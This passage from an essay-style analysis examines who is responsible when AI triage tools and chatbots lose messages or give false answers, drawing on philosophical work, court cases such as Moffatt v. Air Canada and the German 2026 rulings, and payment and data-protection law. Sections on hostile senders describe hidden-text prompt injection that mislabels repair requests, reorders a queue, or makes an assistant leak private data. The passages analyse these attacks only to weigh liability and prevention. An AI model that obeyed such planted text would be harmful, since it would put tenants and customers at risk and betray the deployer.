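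Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge of this kind in a footnote. He says that knowing that "97% of elevators" run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so does not help to settle responsibility. That is right if the question is who decided that this tenant's email needed no reply, since nobody did. But the landlord had full control over its decision to expose its tenants to a known rate of error. In another footnote he concedes, similarly, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising the dangers. He adds that there may have been no safer system to choose, but the landlord did have a safer option, because a person can read 400 short emails in a few hours.

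A gap could still arise if everyone had been careful. Suppose the landlord had tested the tool thoroughly and found no errors, the clerk had read a sample every week, and the tool supplier had checked a new version of the model before switching to it. If the new version then misread this one email, it might be unfair to blame anybody, but the tenant would still have hospital bills. The law can require a landlord or its insurer to compensate a tenant without finding anyone at fault, so there can be legal responsibility here without moral responsibility, although Matthias mostly treats the two together. He notes that society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxation and insurance.

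### The moral crumple zone

Thompson and Matthias worry that nobody will take the blame, while Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that the wrong person will. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

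Her argument starts from the fact that control over such a system is spread among designers, managers, regulators and operators. The operator is the last person who could have intervened, and the operator's action is the easiest to see, so journalists and official reports concentrate on it. As a result, the operator receives more blame than their control justifies, while the decisions that limited that control receive less attention.

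Elish supports this with two accidents. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the tank's water level, and the indirect reading misled them. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters where the accident began. Early headlines blamed "human error". In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed, killing all 228 people on board, after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who reacted wrongly. News reports emphasised the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

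The operators in both accidents made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that their share of the blame was disproportionate. Her claim concerns public perceptions of blame, mostly in America, rather than legal liability. Two chosen cases cannot show how common the pattern is, and she gives a counterexample. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and after months of inquiries, investigators had already traced it to the software by the time the accidents became public.

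The clerk is more exposed to blame than those technicians because she could have opened the email. The archive log probably records her name and the minute she cleared the queue, but the decision to give her 20 minutes may not be recorded anywhere. Clearing 400 messages in 20 minutes allows three seconds for each. If she was told to do that, she had almost no control over the result, and the experiments on reviewers in the previous section suggest that a more conscientious clerk would also have missed errors. If she had the whole afternoon and was told to open every message, she bears a real share of the blame, and it would be wrong to call her a crumple zone.

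Elish explains that aviation regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes badly, the pilot is officially the only part of the system that can have failed. A tool supplier could easily achieve much the same result with terms saying that "labels are suggestions and staff must review them". However often the labels were wrong, the product would meet its description, and any harm would be blamed on a failure to review.

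An essay published by AIhub extends Elish's idea to the time before an accident, when the nearest employee also does the corrective work that prevents most failures and the AI system gets the credit. If the clerk had been rescuing two or three repair requests from the queue each week without recording them, the landlord's complaint figures would have made the tool look safe. A manager might have cut her time because of those figures.

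### Sharing responsibility and assigning it in advance

Blaming the landlord more need not mean blaming the clerk less, although people often talk as if it must. Compensation does involve such a trade-off, because the tenant should recover her losses only once. But if two employees each have a duty to check that a gas valve is closed and neither does, each is fully responsible for failing to check it. Similarly, the landlord's decision to have messages archived unread is no more defensible because the tool supplier chose a misleading label. This weakens the many-hands argument, which assumes that more contributors means less blame for each.

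Thompson observes that individual faults, even when added together, can seem trivial beside the harm an organisation causes. An overworked manager who approved a careless procedure has not done something as bad as injuring a tenant on purpose. He proposes appointing particular people to monitor how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty and somebody is later hurt, it is clear whom to blame, even though many people contributed to the harm.

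Thompson wants these overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable but admits that the two requirements conflict, because the people who know most about an organisation usually depend on it. In the landlord's case, the manager who bought the tool knows it best and has the most to lose from reporting that it fails.

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed framework for teams that work with AI, similarly suggests that every AI output in daily work should have a named human owner. Bara has not yet tested the framework in the field. If the landlord makes the clerk the owner of 400 labels that she has no time to check, it deliberately creates a moral crumple zone. An owner needs enough authority to change the threshold, slow the queue or stop using the tool, so the landlord would probably have to name a manager.

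Bara also describes why ownership may mean little in practice. Organisations adopt AI to save the time of their most skilled people, but checking its output requires those people's skills. For example, a repairs supervisor would immediately recognise the danger in a message about a sparking socket, but the landlord bought the tool so that she would not have to read the messages.

### A sender who does not know there was a decision

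The arguments so far concern who deserves blame, not whether anybody has to answer for the decision. Having to answer for a decision requires a forum that can question and sanction, as in the definition of accountability that Kun uses, which draws on an influential 2007 account by the political scientist Mark Bovens. Kun traces the idea to the Magna Carta of 1215, which let 25 barons use force against the king if he broke its terms. The procedure began when somebody reported an offence to four of the barons.

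The tenant cannot take that step. Like the bank customer whose complaint goes unanswered, she knows only that she has had no reply, and she may assume that an electrician is on the way. After her injury she will ask questions, and a court or regulator may obtain the records. But if the landlord's tool mislabels ten urgent requests a year, most will probably lead to a cold flat or a second email, with nobody asking why the first went unanswered. If accountability depends on complaints, organisations will therefore answer only for errors with visible consequences.

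This also weakens prevention. Kun quotes Bovens's observation that organisations anticipate a forum's negative judgement and adjust their policies beforehand. A landlord that expects nobody to discover its sorting errors has little reason to make such adjustments.

Bovens's account allows someone other than the sender to be the forum. An auditor or a tenants' panel could inspect a sample of archived messages without waiting for a complaint. The landlord could also tell senders what it has decided. An automatic message saying "We have filed your email as needing no reply. If this is wrong, call this number" would have let the tenant dispute the decision four days before the accident.

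Discussing the decision is harder because the landlord may be unable to explain why this email received its label. The tool supplier wrote the instructions, and the model supplier trained the model. A forum that can question only the landlord might learn that the tool made a mistake but not why.

### The tool as the landlord's agent

Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them as such. They wrote the newspaper essay after a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. A company is liable for errors in summaries by writers it employs, and it is bound by contracts that a human agent signs in its name. If it could escape these obligations by using AI for the same work, it would have a reason to replace people with AI even where the AI was worse.

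This rule helps the tenant because she needs to identify only one party. If a human sorter had put her email on the wrong pile, nobody would expect her to sue the sorter or the college that trained him. The landlord would be responsible for the sorter's mistake, and on this view it is also responsible for the tool's. The rule also gives the landlord a reason to use whichever causes less harm, people or software, because it is liable for the mistakes of both.

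Most of Schneier and Sanders's examples concern things an AI system says, such as a false summary or bad advice, while the tenant's injury followed from silence. The rule still extends fairly naturally to her case. It might also help her show that the landlord had received her email, because in common-law countries notice to an agent with authority to receive it generally counts as notice to the person the agent works for.

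The comparison with employees is less exact on fault. An employer usually pays for an employee's mistake only if the employee was careless, and software cannot be careless in the ordinary sense. A court could ask whether a reasonable clerk would have made the same mistake, or it could make the landlord pay for all of the tool's errors. The essay does not choose between these standards, although they could give different results for an ambiguous email that many people would also have misread.

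Schneier and Sanders accept that liability could make some uses of AI unprofitable, and say they are "OK with this outcome". Critics could reply that some useful systems would disappear too, an objection that is strongest where no person would otherwise do the work. The landlord had staff who read repair requests before it bought the tool, so its tenants would lose little if the tool became too expensive to use.

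### The case for placing more on suppliers

If only the deployer is held responsible, the companies that know most about the system may have little reason to improve it. If a tool buries one urgent request in every 5,000 messages, a landlord that receives 500 messages a month would encounter the error about once in ten months and might take it for bad luck. Across a supplier's 200 such customers, the tool would make about 20 of these errors a month. If customers report even a few of them, the supplier can recognise the pattern, correct the label for every customer and warn those who archive messages unread.

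A small landlord also has little power to inspect the tool or negotiate its terms. Frankfurt Kurnit, an American law firm, reads the US ruling in *Mobley v. Workday* as a sign that a supplier can be directly liable when its tool acts as the customer's agent. On that reading, treating the tool as the customer's agent would not protect the supplier.

Suppliers should bear only limited responsibility. The tool supplier cannot know that one customer uses "no reply needed" for newsletters and another for a mailbox where tenants report sparking sockets. If it warned customers against archiving repair mail unread, the landlord bears more of the blame. The model supplier is further removed, since it sells a general product and may never learn that anybody uses it to sort repair requests. It should answer for its claims about the model and any changes it made without notice, but hardly for the wording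 of a label it never saw.

The most convincing division of responsibility makes the landlord answerable to the tenant and lets the landlord recover part of the cost from the suppliers, according to what each knew and could have changed. This works only if the contracts allow it. If a supplier's terms exclude all liability, the landlord bears losses it could not have prevented, and Nissenbaum's complaint about ownership without liability still applies.

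### When a hostile sender causes the error

Suppose the tool read the tenant's email correctly at first, but a man with a grudge against the landlord had sent an email with hidden text that made the tool label every repair request from one building "no reply needed". His email could affect the others because the tool processed each day's messages together.

The attacker now deserves the most blame. He knew what he was doing, chose to do it and intended tenants to suffer. Matthias's responsibility gap closes, at least in principle, because somebody controlled the outcome. This may not help the tenant much in practice, since the landlord may never identify the attacker, and the attacker may have no money.

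The attacker's guilt does not excuse the others. Thompson's test for ignorance is whether a mistake of that kind was probable, and researchers have publicly documented prompt injection for years. The tool supplier's position changes the most of the companies involved. It chose to process the messages together, although processing them separately would have confined the attack to the attacker's own email. The model supplier cannot offer a model that resists every attack, but it can publish how often attacks succeed, and it deserves more blame if it exaggerated the model's resistance. The landlord remains responsible for a procedure in which nobody read the messages, because that procedure let a wrong label lead to a missed repair, whatever caused the label to be wrong.

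The clerk's share of the responsibility stays about the same or shrinks. She could not see the hidden text, only a queue that looked normal. If the attack had put 60 repair requests from one building under the label, an attentive clerk might have noticed, but only if the screen showed the subject lines and she had time to read them.

Under the agency argument, the landlord is like an employer whose clerk has fallen for a forged letter. The employer may have a defence if the forgery was good and its checks were reasonable, but a much weaker one if it told the clerk to act on every letter without checking it. Schneier and Sanders do not discuss attackers, but their point about incentives applies here. If any sign of manipulation excused the deployer, organisations would have less reason to protect their systems and more reason to blame unexplained errors on hackers. The landlord holds the emails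 and the logs, so it is reasonable to expect the landlord to prove an attack took place.

Some manipulation is less malicious. A tenant who has waited months for a new boiler might hide text in her email to move it to the top of the queue, which might push down another tenant's report of a sparking socket. The first tenant deserves some blame for cheating, but she did not intend to hurt anyone and probably did not know how the queue worked. More of the responsibility then falls on the landlord and the tool supplier, who could have prevented one tenant's email from changing another's place in the queue.

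## Court decisions on lost messages and wrong answers

Courts have decided several cases in which a spam filter blocked a court notice, so a law firm missed a deadline or a hearing and had to explain why to a judge. In other cases, a company's AI system gave the public false information and the company denied responsibility for it.

### The filter that deleted suspected spam

In *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe, LLC* (2017), a Florida District Court of Appeal refused to help a client whose lawyers had missed the deadline to appeal. A trial judge had ordered the utilities authority to pay legal fees after a dispute over the compulsory purchase of land. The court clerk emailed the order to the authority's law firm, Odom & Barlow, on 20 March 2014. The firm said it did not receive a copy until after the deadline. As much as $1 million was at stake, according to ABA Journal's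 *Law firm's automatic deletion of spam emails*.

The firm asked the trial judge to issue the order again, which would have given it a new chance to appeal. Florida judges can grant such requests for "excusable neglect", which covers clerical errors, reasonable misunderstandings and "a system gone awry", but not gross neglect or a conscious decision to ignore a legal requirement.

The clerk's records showed that the firm's mail server had accepted the email without an error, which one expert compared to putting a letter in a mailbox. The firm's former IT consultant, William Hankins, thought the spam filter might have deleted the email, but nobody could prove it. The firm had no backups and had set its server not to keep logs, to save disk space.

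Hankins's evidence was still damaging. In 2011 the firm had set its filter to permanently delete suspected spam without notifying anyone. Hankins had warned that the filter was very unreliable and could delete legitimate mail, and had recommended paying an outside company to filter mail. Richard Barlow, one of the firm's lawyers, did not want to spend the money. Another expert said he would make a client sign a waiver before setting up a filter this way.

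The appeal judges held that the trial judge could find that the firm had made "a conscious decision to use a defective email system" to save money, and that such a decision could not be excusable neglect. They also criticised the firm for not checking the docket, the court's public list of filings and orders. The opposing firm had a paralegal check it every three weeks. The opposing lawyer had also suggested a joint request to find out why the orders were taking so long, but Barlow had refused.

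One part of the reasoning is weak. The judges also faulted the firm for refusing to buy an online backup system, which would have cost about $700 to $1,200 a year. Hankins recommended that system in 2015, a year after the order went missing, so the refusal could not have contributed to the loss. But the firm had rejected his advice about the filter long before, and it would have found the order by checking the docket, whatever the filter did.

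*Emerald Coast* is a published appeal decision, so it carries more weight than the filter cases from outside Florida described below. But the appeal judges decided only that the ruling was within the trial judge's discretion. Another trial judge could have drawn different conclusions from the evidence about the filter.

### A similar mistake that a judge excused

In *Pace et al. vs. AIG* (2010), the United States District Court for the Northern District of Illinois gave Baron & Budd, a law firm that was itself a party to the case, more time to appeal after a spam filter diverted the court's notice. The firm had until 29 April 2010 to appeal, but its lead lawyer, Brent Rosenthal, didn't learn of the decision until he checked the docket on 20 May. The firm asked for an extension a week later.

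None of the five other lawyers listed on the case received the notice either. Two had left the firm, and three were local lawyers who had not signed up for electronic notices.

Judge David Coar considered the harm to the other side, the length of the delay, the reason for it and whether the firm had acted in good faith. He found that the lawyers had neglected their duty to monitor the docket. He called it a close case but decided that their neglect was excusable. Nothing had happened in the case between July 2008 and March 2010, so they had less reason to check the docket often. They had otherwise been diligent, and the short delay did not harm AIG.

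AIG cited cases in which judges had rejected the spam filter excuse. Coar said that the lawyers in those cases had also lacked diligence in other ways, or that the judges had not believed them. He had no reason to doubt Rosenthal, because the firm's IT manager supplied a sworn statement and a screenshot showing that the system had classified the notice as spam.

The firm could produce that screenshot because its filter had put the notice in a folder instead of deleting it. Odom & Barlow had no comparable evidence. A quarantine can therefore also help an organisation prove what went wrong.

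Baron & Budd at first argued that it had never "received" the notice, but later conceded that it had. The concession fits the mailbox comparison in *Emerald Coast*, in which a message arrives when the recipient's server accepts it, whether or not anybody reads it. Both cases concern court notices, however, and the law may define receipt differently for other messages.

Coar's order does not bind other judges. It shows that a blocked notice does not automatically count as inexcusable neglect.

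### A stricter setting and a missed hearing

A law firm in a 2007 Colorado case missed a hearing because its spam filter had blocked the court's notice, and the judge ordered it to pay the fees and expenses of the opposing lawyers who had attended. ABC News' *Overzealous Spam Filter Proves Costly for Lawyers* reports that an IT administrator at the firm, Franklin D. Azar & Associates, made the filter stricter on 21 May after complaints about pornographic spam. The filter then began to block email from the federal court, including the notice of the hearing on 30 May. A lawyer who had written about the case expected the order to cost the firm several thousand dollars.

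The judge wrote that adding the court's domain to a list of approved senders would have been "a very simple task". The list would have helped if the firm had applied it only to messages that passed the email authentication checks. Matt Kesner, the chief technology officer of another law firm, Fenwick & West, told ABC News that he avoided such lists because staff have to maintain them by hand and can make mistakes. His firm instead let through more spam than other businesses do, which is consistent with the cost-based threshold rule when losing a legitimate message would be very harmful.

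### A missed deadline without a faulty filter

Florida's First District returned to the subject in July 2025 in *Hanniford, Hanniford v. United Services Automobile Association* (Kelsey, 2025), a case about hurricane damage. The homeowners had a repair estimate of more than $317,000, and an arbitrator had awarded them an amount they considered far too low. They had 20 days to ask for a trial, but their law firm missed the deadline.

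The case involved email, but no one showed that a filter had failed. The arbitrator had sent the award through the court's electronic filing portal and to the personal work address of the lawyer then handling the case. That lawyer was about to leave and did not enter the deadline in the firm's calendar. The insurer's lawyer mentioned the award in several emails to him and a colleague. He did not reply, and the colleague promised to look into the matter but never got back to her.

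The firm explained that its calendar system captured only messages sent to a shared address, not those to individual lawyers. Judge Kelsey found this unpersuasive because there was no evidence that the firm had kept its contact details in the portal up to date or checked the docket. She cited *Emerald Coast* and added that checking every three weeks was probably not often enough. The homeowners, whom she described as innocent, lost their chance of a trial.

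She also notes that Florida courts excuse clerical errors and technological failures beyond a lawyer's control more readily than a lawyer's own inaction. A firm that uses an AI triage tool might therefore argue that a wrong label was a technological failure. *Emerald Coast* suggests that a judge would then ask how the firm chose and supervised the tool.

### What the judges weighed

Three facts about the recipient's conduct help to explain the results in the filter cases:

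| Case | Did the firm know of the defect? | Was there a simple safeguard? | Could it have learned of the message another way? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Emerald Coast* | Yes, its consultant had warned it | Yes, it could have stopped the filter deleting mail without an alert | Yes, from the docket | No new chance to appeal |
| *Pace* | The order mentions no warning | The order does not discuss one | Yes, from the docket, which its lawyer did check, though late | Extension granted |
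| Azar | It had just made the filter stricter, but apparently did not foresee the effect | Yes, it could have approved the court's domain | Not reported | Firm pays the other side's costs |

Odom & Barlow's knowledge of the defect hurt it most, because it meant the loss resulted from a choice rather than an accident. This could discourage organisations from auditing their filters, since an audit that finds a filter blocking 2% of legitimate mail is also evidence that the organisation knew of the problem. But avoiding audits would be a poor way to escape liability, because the Florida judges also objected to the lack of "any safeguards or oversight". An organisation that finds errors and corrects them is in the strongest position.

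The duty to check the docket applies less directly outside the courts. A law firm can look up an order that its filter has deleted, but no public docket lists the complaints customers send to a bank. The bank could argue that it had no other way to learn of a complaint. The customer could argue more persuasively that the bank held the only copy she had sent it and could have inspected its own quarantine.

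In all these cases, the law firm that lost or ignored the message was either asking a court to excuse it or answering for its absence. None of the courts decided what an organisation owes the sender of a message it blocks.

### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a Canadian small-claims tribunal decided on 14 February 2024, is the best-known case about a company's chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the airline's website to book a flight after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim a reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but Air Canada required passengers to apply before they travelled, and it refused his claim. *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Hedley, 2024) reproduces passages of the decision.

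Business Law Today reports that the airline admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that its answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt then went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. He asked for C$880, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*.

He won on the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. As the law firm Lerners explains, the tribunal found that:

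- Air Canada owed him a duty of care.
- It made an untrue or misleading statement through the chatbot.
- It did so negligently.
- He relied on the statement.
- He lost money as a result.

The airline lost even though it had linked to the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the airline's website more than another.

According to Lerners, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". Many reports present that description as the airline's own claim. Rivers rejected the argument and held the airline responsible for the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or from the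 chatbot. Schneier and Sanders argue that a company should answer for its AI agents, which leads to the same result.

Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages (Mondaq, *Airline Ordered to Compensate a BC Man*), and C$812.02 in total with the other amounts the tribunal added (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026). The tribunal does not set binding precedents, and Moffatt had to show negligence, so PYMNTS overstates the ruling when it writes that it established companies' liability for their AI systems' output, whether or not a false statement was intentional. The tribunal found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence.

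Another company might also have a better defence under its contract. Air Canada tried to rely on its terms but did not prove what they said. Low, writing to an email list for legal scholars, wondered whether such terms would hold up against a consumer. Hedley called the case "a low-level decision" and thought the problem had received only superficial analysis. The decision's reasoning is still persuasive because it is ordinary. A customer who relies on a false answer loses the same amount whether the company wrote it on a web page or generated it with a chatbot.

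### The German rulings of 2026

On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm reached a similar conclusion when it ruled against Aesthetify, a German company that offers cosmetic treatments. The company's chatbot had described its two managing directors, who are doctors, as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery (Eckert, 2026, *Liability for AI*). They did not hold those titles.

The consumer association that brought the case, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, has published the judgment. It notes that the company's website had never called the directors specialists. The website had advertised that some of the company's other doctors, including former employees, held specialist qualifications. The chatbot may have mixed up the two groups, but this is only a guess.

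Aesthetify GmbH argued that its chatbot was a third party. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court rejected this defence and compares the result with *Moffatt*. HÄRTING's *A chatbot gone astray* reports that the judges treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct under competition law. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the company would be responsible even if it had given the chatbot only correct data.

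The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the false claims. Because a consumer association brought the case, the court did not need to find that any patient had lost money. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so as of June 2026 the judgment was not final.

Sixteen days after the Hamm ruling, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled on the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. When a user typed the name of a publisher's online shop, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI summary then reported signs of fraud and wrongly linked two related publishers to other companies. One source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention either publisher.

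Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. A German search engine is normally liable for such information only after somebody points out an obvious violation, because it cannot check every page it finds and the internet would be hard to use without search engines. The judges held that this protection did not apply to the summary, which organised the material in its own way, used its own words and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. People could also search the internet without the summary.

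Google added that users know they should check AI answers against the links. LG München I replied that a statement's publisher remains liable even if readers could find out that it is false. It compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. It also said the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links.

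The case also involved a misdirected message. On 2 February 2026, the publishers sent Google a formal complaint, including by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they then used. The judges considered whether Google might have to check a summary only after a complaint. They said the publishers had complained both ways, so they did not have to decide whether the email alone would have been enough.

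The judges prohibited most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and made Google pay 80% of the court costs. They refused to prohibit two others because the publishers had not shown that one was false and the summaries did not contain the other. The order was interim, and the publishers received no damages. Xpert.Digital (2026) reported in mid-June that Google intended to appeal.

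Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees a pattern in these rulings and two from September 2025. In the earlier two, a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that such liability could arise under competition law, and a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's invented statement. He concludes that any company that places a generative AI system between itself and the public "now owns what that system says". That conclusion is premature because the Hamm and Munich rulings may change on appeal and the four courts applied different laws. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) is more cautious, describing the Munich ruling and a Berlin one from a few days later as part of an emerging debate.

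The Munich ruling also differs from *Moffatt* in what the claimant had to prove. The publishers wanted Google to stop making false statements, so they did not have to show negligence, whereas Moffatt wanted compensation and had to show it. A bank customer whose complaint a chatbot mishandles would usually want her money back, so the Munich ruling would help her less than its broad language suggests.

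It is also uncertain whether the reasoning extends to summaries that only employees read. Google published false claims to anyone who searched for the company. If a bank's summariser wrongly reports that a customer has admitted making a payment, the statement stays inside the bank, so the customer's main complaint would be that the bank had failed to investigate.

American courts may soon consider similar questions. Kumari's *Who's liable when AI gets it wrong?* describes a defamation suit by Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota. Wolf River says Google's summary included a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and that none of the cited sources contained this claim. The Munich court made a similar finding about the sources in its case.

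### An invented policy that never reached court

Companies sometimes correct a chatbot's mistake before anybody sues. In April 2025, an AI support bot named Sam at Cursor, which makes software for programmers, wrongly told a customer that each subscription now covered only one device. PYMNTS reports that the story spread on Reddit and Hacker News before Cursor co-founder Michael Truell wrote that the bot was wrong and customers could use the product on several machines.

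Cursor's bot and Air Canada's chatbot each gave customers a rule that did not exist. Truell withdrew Cursor's false rule, while Air Canada admitted that its chatbot had misled Moffatt but still refused to pay him. Cursor could correct its mistake cheaply by telling customers to carry on as before, whereas Moffatt had already paid for his flight.

No court considered the Cursor incident, so whether the company was legally liable is undecided. A customer who bought a second subscription because of the false rule might have had a claim like Moffatt's, but one who only cancelled her subscription in annoyance would have found it hard to show a loss.

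### Questions these cases leave open

If a filter blocks a message, the sender would have to bring a different kind of case. The Republican National Committee's suit over Gmail's filtering was similar, but it failed partly because the filtering is a service to Gmail's users, not to outside senders. That reasoning might not protect the bank in the earlier example, because the bank already owed duties to the customer who wrote to it.

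A customer would still have to prove that her email arrived. In *Emerald Coast*, the clerk's IT director produced a log showing that the firm's server had accepted the message. A customer would have to get such a record from her email provider, which may have deleted it by the time she realises something is wrong. She would also have to show that her message met the legal requirements for a notice.

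*Moffatt* would help her only if the bank had told her something false. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a chatbot can say nothing false and still fail to pass on a message that starts a legal procedure. Her claim would then depend on the bank's duty to act on the message.

The decisions above also do not involve an outsider manipulating an assistant. Suppose hidden text in an email makes a company's assistant send a customer's private data to a stranger. The customer could argue, as Moffatt did, that the company failed to take reasonable care. Published attacks would help her show that the danger was foreseeable, and a warning from IT staff that the company rejected would resemble Hankins's advice in *Emerald Coast*. The company could reply that even a careful deployer cannot stop every attack.

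The Munich ruling would not settle that dispute. The judges held Google responsible partly because only Google could influence its algorithms and what its AI offered, but an attacker who hides instructions in an email also influences what the assistant does. A court could still hold the company responsible because it gave the assistant access to the data, but the court would need to explain why the attacker's influence did not change that conclusion.

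A customer who manipulates a chatbot would have a much weaker claim. If she tricked it into promising a refund, she could hardly say that the promise misled her.

The cases also leave open how a deployer and its provider should divide a loss. Moffatt claimed against the airline, and the consumer association claimed against the clinic company, so neither case decided what a software supplier owed the deployer. The question did not arise for Google, which supplied and operated its own AI system. A small business that pays a customer because a chatbot it bought made a mistake would have to rely mainly on its contract with the supplier to recover the money.

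### Why reported cases are a biased sample

An error leads to a reported case only if somebody discovers it, can prove it and thinks the loss is worth pursuing. Lost court notices are unusually likely to meet these conditions, because the court keeps a public copy and a record of delivery, and a missed deadline or hearing soon comes to light. A customer whose complaint disappears has none of these advantages. Law firms therefore appear in the filter cases far more often than their share of lost mail would suggest.

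Some failures do no lasting harm and so never reach a judge. Kesner told ABC News that Fenwick & West had also missed emailed court notices, but had never missed a court date as a result. If the Azar firm's lawyers had checked the docket before the hearing, nobody outside the firm would have heard about its filter's error.

Small claims leave even fewer records. Moffatt recovered about C$800, enough for only a few hours of a lawyer's time, and his case became famous partly because the airline's argument was unusual. Travel Market Report's *A Legal Analysis of the Air Canada AI Chatbot Decision* notes that American small-claims courts do not usually issue written opinions. An American passenger could win the same case without leaving a written decision. Companies can also pay an unhappy customer before a case begins, particularly when the sum is small and the publicity would be bad.

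The number of reported cases therefore cannot show how often AI intermediaries lose messages or give false answers. The outcomes of those cases also do not indicate a typical claimant's chances of winning, because companies have good reason to settle claims they expect to lose, and customers often drop claims they cannot prove.

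## Legal duties and organisational controls

Laws and regulators set many of the deadlines that an organisation can miss when it loses a message, and some rules also limit how it may automate its decisions. Hardly any of these rules mention message filtering, so the organisation has to work out from their general wording whether they cover a complaint that its software blocks or ranks low.

### Payment disputes in the United States

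The bank customer's rights depend on the kind of card she used. Regulation E covers electronic payments from a bank account, including debit card payments, while Regulation Z covers consumer credit, including credit cards.

For a debit card, the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors* requires the bank to act on an oral or written notice of an error that arrives within 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing the error. The notice must allow the bank to identify the customer and her account, indicate why she thinks there is an error and, as far as possible, give the error's type, date and amount. Her three-sentence email does most of this but omits her account number. It is still effective if the bank can identify the account another way. Because oral notice is enough, a customer who reports the payment to a bank's telephone chatbot may also trigger the deadline.

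The bank must decide within 10 business days of receiving the notice whether an error occurred. It can take up to 45 days, or 90 for debit card purchases, if it provisionally returns the money within those 10 business days. If her complaint waited three weeks in a general queue, the bank would miss the first deadline and lose the option to extend it.

The regulation does not cover a customer who asks whether a payment has gone through without asserting an error. The faulty AI summary in the first example made the customer's complaint look like such an inquiry, but the bank's duty depends on what she wrote. A request for documents or other information also counts as notice of an error unless the customer clearly wants a duplicate for their records. A bank's triage classifier should therefore send unclear messages about payments to the disputes team.

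A bank may require customers to give notice at a telephone number or address that it has disclosed, but only if it maintains reasonable procedures for referring customers who contact it another way, such as at an address from an old letter. A bank that silently discards those customers' emails would hardly meet that condition.

If she had used a credit card, the same email would probably not count as a billing dispute. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* requires a written notice that reaches the address the card issuer has disclosed for such notices, again within 60 days. An email satisfies this if the issuer has said it accepts electronic notices and the customer uses the method it specified. The issuer must acknowledge a valid notice in writing within 30 days, unless it has already resolved the dispute. It must resolve the dispute within two complete billing cycles, and never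 take more than 90 days. An issuer that believes the charge was correct but fails to send the required explanation generally still has to credit the disputed amount.

Both deadlines run from receipt, so a low ranking does not extend them. Neither section specifies whether a bank has received an email that its own filter blocked. In *Pace*, the law firm conceded that it had received a court notice sent to its spam folder, and a court might likewise treat a dispute email in a bank's quarantine as received. The bank would have a better argument if its server had refused the email during the connection, since the customer's email service should then have told her that delivery failed.

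Banks can misroute customers' error notices even without AI. *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, published in the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Compliance Outlook*, lists failure to start an investigation promptly among common violations. Wipfli's *Regulation E* reports that the consultancy occasionally finds frontline employees who do not immediately pass notices to the right department. A bank considering a classifier should therefore compare the disputes the classifier misses with those its staff miss.

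### Decisions without human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In the *SCHUFA* case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An urgency score that largely determines when someone reads a message might also count as such a decision.

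The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. An organisation that takes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement must now do four things for the person affected:

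- give her information about the decision;
- let her make representations about it;
- let her obtain human intervention;
- let her contest it.

The law remains stricter for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health information. These decisions require either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a basis in law or a contract. This matters to benefits offices and clinics because the messages they receive often describe illnesses.

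Whether these articles cover message sorting depends on what counts as a decision. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, defines a decision broadly as a conclusion, reached after some analysis, that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. Software that only applies a simple rule that a person has set does not make its own decision. A server that refuses every attachment over 20 megabytes is therefore outside the articles, but a classifier that evaluates a claimant's message may be covered.

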